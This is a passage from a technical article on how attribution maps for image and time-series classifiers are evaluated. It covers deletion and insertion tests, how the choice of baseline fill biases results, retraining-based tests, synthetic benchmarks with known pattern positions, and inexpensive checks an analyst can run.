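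Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five ways of filling removed segments, four segment counts and two versions of ResNet50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most important features were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Combining both removal orders into one score reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

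The study also measured how much Shapley values gain when they are computed with the same fill as the test. When the test used the mean colour, Shapley values computed with the mean colour scored 0.044 higher than those computed by inpainting from nearby pixels. When the test used inpainting, the inpainted version scored 0.070 higher. The matching fill scored best with a few very small exceptions. The authors point out that the effect has limits. In the inpainting test, even the worst mismatched Shapley values scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for a method that removes one segment at a time, as occlusion does.

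Picard and colleagues tested the combined score again with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and found that it still depended on the fill. They say it is just as unstable as deletion and insertion, and suggest that the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. This may partly explain the different results, although the earlier study did include patches from other photographs, which made the original prediction fall steeply. Exact agreement is also harder to reach with 12 methods than with a handful, because 12 methods can be ranked in 479 million different orders.

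Even perfect agreement between fills wouldn't show that the ranking was right. In the dog example, ranking the sky first gives a total of 7.5 with black patches, and the reverse order gives 8.0. The combined score is therefore positive for the wrong map and negative for the right one.

### Adapting the model to the test

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked features, retraining the network on the altered inputs and then measuring its accuracy. In their test, many popular attribution methods appeared no better than a random ranking of features.

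One explanation, from Cai, Ardoin and colleagues in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), is that features with negative scores stay in the image when the highest-scoring features are removed first. A patch of fur may raise the "dog" logit but raise the "wolf" logit more, which lowers the probability of "dog". The patch then gets a negative score for "dog" and stays in the image, where the retrained network can use it to recognise the dog. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution method looks bad even if its scores were correct.

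One proposed test keeps the highest-ranked features and removes the rest. Its fastest version retrains only the network's final layer, with 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Most of the network stays unchanged, so the result better reflects the original model. A companion test removes features by the absolute value of their scores, and a good method should produce a large gap between the two accuracy curves.

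This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but leaves some of the circularity. Cai and colleagues fill the removed features with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, because they consider a different one a source of bias. Integrated Gradients then scores best, as they expected from theory, and they count this in favour of their tests. On ImageNet, the gap for Integrated Gradients was 21.5 with a ResNet50 but only 3.3 with a transformer, which they attribute to weaknesses in the method. The study doesn't test occlusion, so we don't know whether the approach would expose a map whose pattern comes from black patches.

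### Time series with known positions

Synthetic data can replace the deletion test by letting researchers compare attributions directly with the known position of the pattern that distinguishes the classes. Baer and colleagues built eight datasets of time series with 150 steps each. Every series consists of random noise plus one pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, at a random position that the researchers recorded. The two classes differ only in the pattern's height or length. The researchers trained two kinds of network on each dataset, then applied occlusion and two gradient-based methods.

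They graded the attributions by how well high scores matched the recorded positions, and by a deletion test in both directions, with zeros and with noise. The two grades often disagreed. The attributions were better by position for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but better by deletion for the other class in six of the eight. The rank correlation between the grades ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

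For example, when the waves had different heights, occlusion's position score on one of the networks was 0.308 for the low wave and 0.681 for the high one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The deletion test, with zeros as the fill, gave 0.561 for the low wave and 0.231 for the high one.

The position score may be the wrong one. A network may recognise a raised stretch from the jump at its start and ignore the rest, so a faithful map would cover only a small part of the recorded position. That position is where the researchers put the evidence, whereas the deletion test measures what the network responds to, including the fill.

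The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates such series and stores the position of each pattern as a mask. It also computes several position scores, including the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask. Baer warns that the generated classes may differ in unintended ways, such as in their overall statistics, and that a network can learn these differences instead of the pattern.

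Synthetic data are especially useful for testing baselines, because the analyst knows the process that generates the background. If the series has not been standardised, the analyst can replace a window with fresh noise from that process without leaving an unusual patch. The analyst can then compare the resulting attribution map with one made with zeros to see how much the zeros add.

### Checks a user can run

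Real photographs rarely come with an answer key, but a few inexpensive checks can reveal problems with a particular map.

An analyst can check a baseline by running the model once on the baseline alone and looking at all the probabilities, not just the top label. A confident prediction shows that the fill is not neutral as a complete image, although a small patch of it may have less effect. Picard and colleagues got confident predictions for most of their fills. Nearly equal probabilities don't prove that a patch is harmless, because it can still create edges, as it did for the edge detector |a − b|.

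**The analyst can slide the window over regions that should not matter.** Even an empty background may matter, since a network may use snow to recognise a husky. To check, the analyst can first replace the region with similar content from other images. If the output barely changes, as with the sky in the dog photograph, a large score from the baseline patch is mostly artefact response. Scores near zero are reassuring only for similar regions, because the response to a black patch can grow with the brightness around it, as in the "clear sky" example. A check on a dark background is therefore weak evidence about a bright object.

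It helps to repeat the map with several window sizes and different kinds of baseline, such as black, the mean colour, a blurred copy and real content from other images. If the highest-ranked regions change with the baseline, no single map can stand as the explanation, though the check doesn't show which map is best. Each may correctly measure the effect of a different replacement, as the three baselines did for f = 2a + 3b. Changes with window size can come from blur in the map or from features that substitute for each other.

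Agreement between fills can also mislead, because different fills may cause the same error. In an area with a brightness of 5, patches of 0 and 10 create equally strong edges, and both score 3.0. A deletion test should include fills that were not used to make the map. If the map does well only with its own fill, it has probably benefited from the match. Even a map that does well with every fill may still depend on an error the fills share.

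**A report should list every setting.** Besides the map settings already listed, these include the input scale and the library version. For a deletion or insertion test, they also include the fill, the number of features replaced at each step and the output recorded. If some are missing, readers can't tell whether two maps conflict about the model or were only made with different settings. A complete list lets others reproduce the map, including any errors in it.
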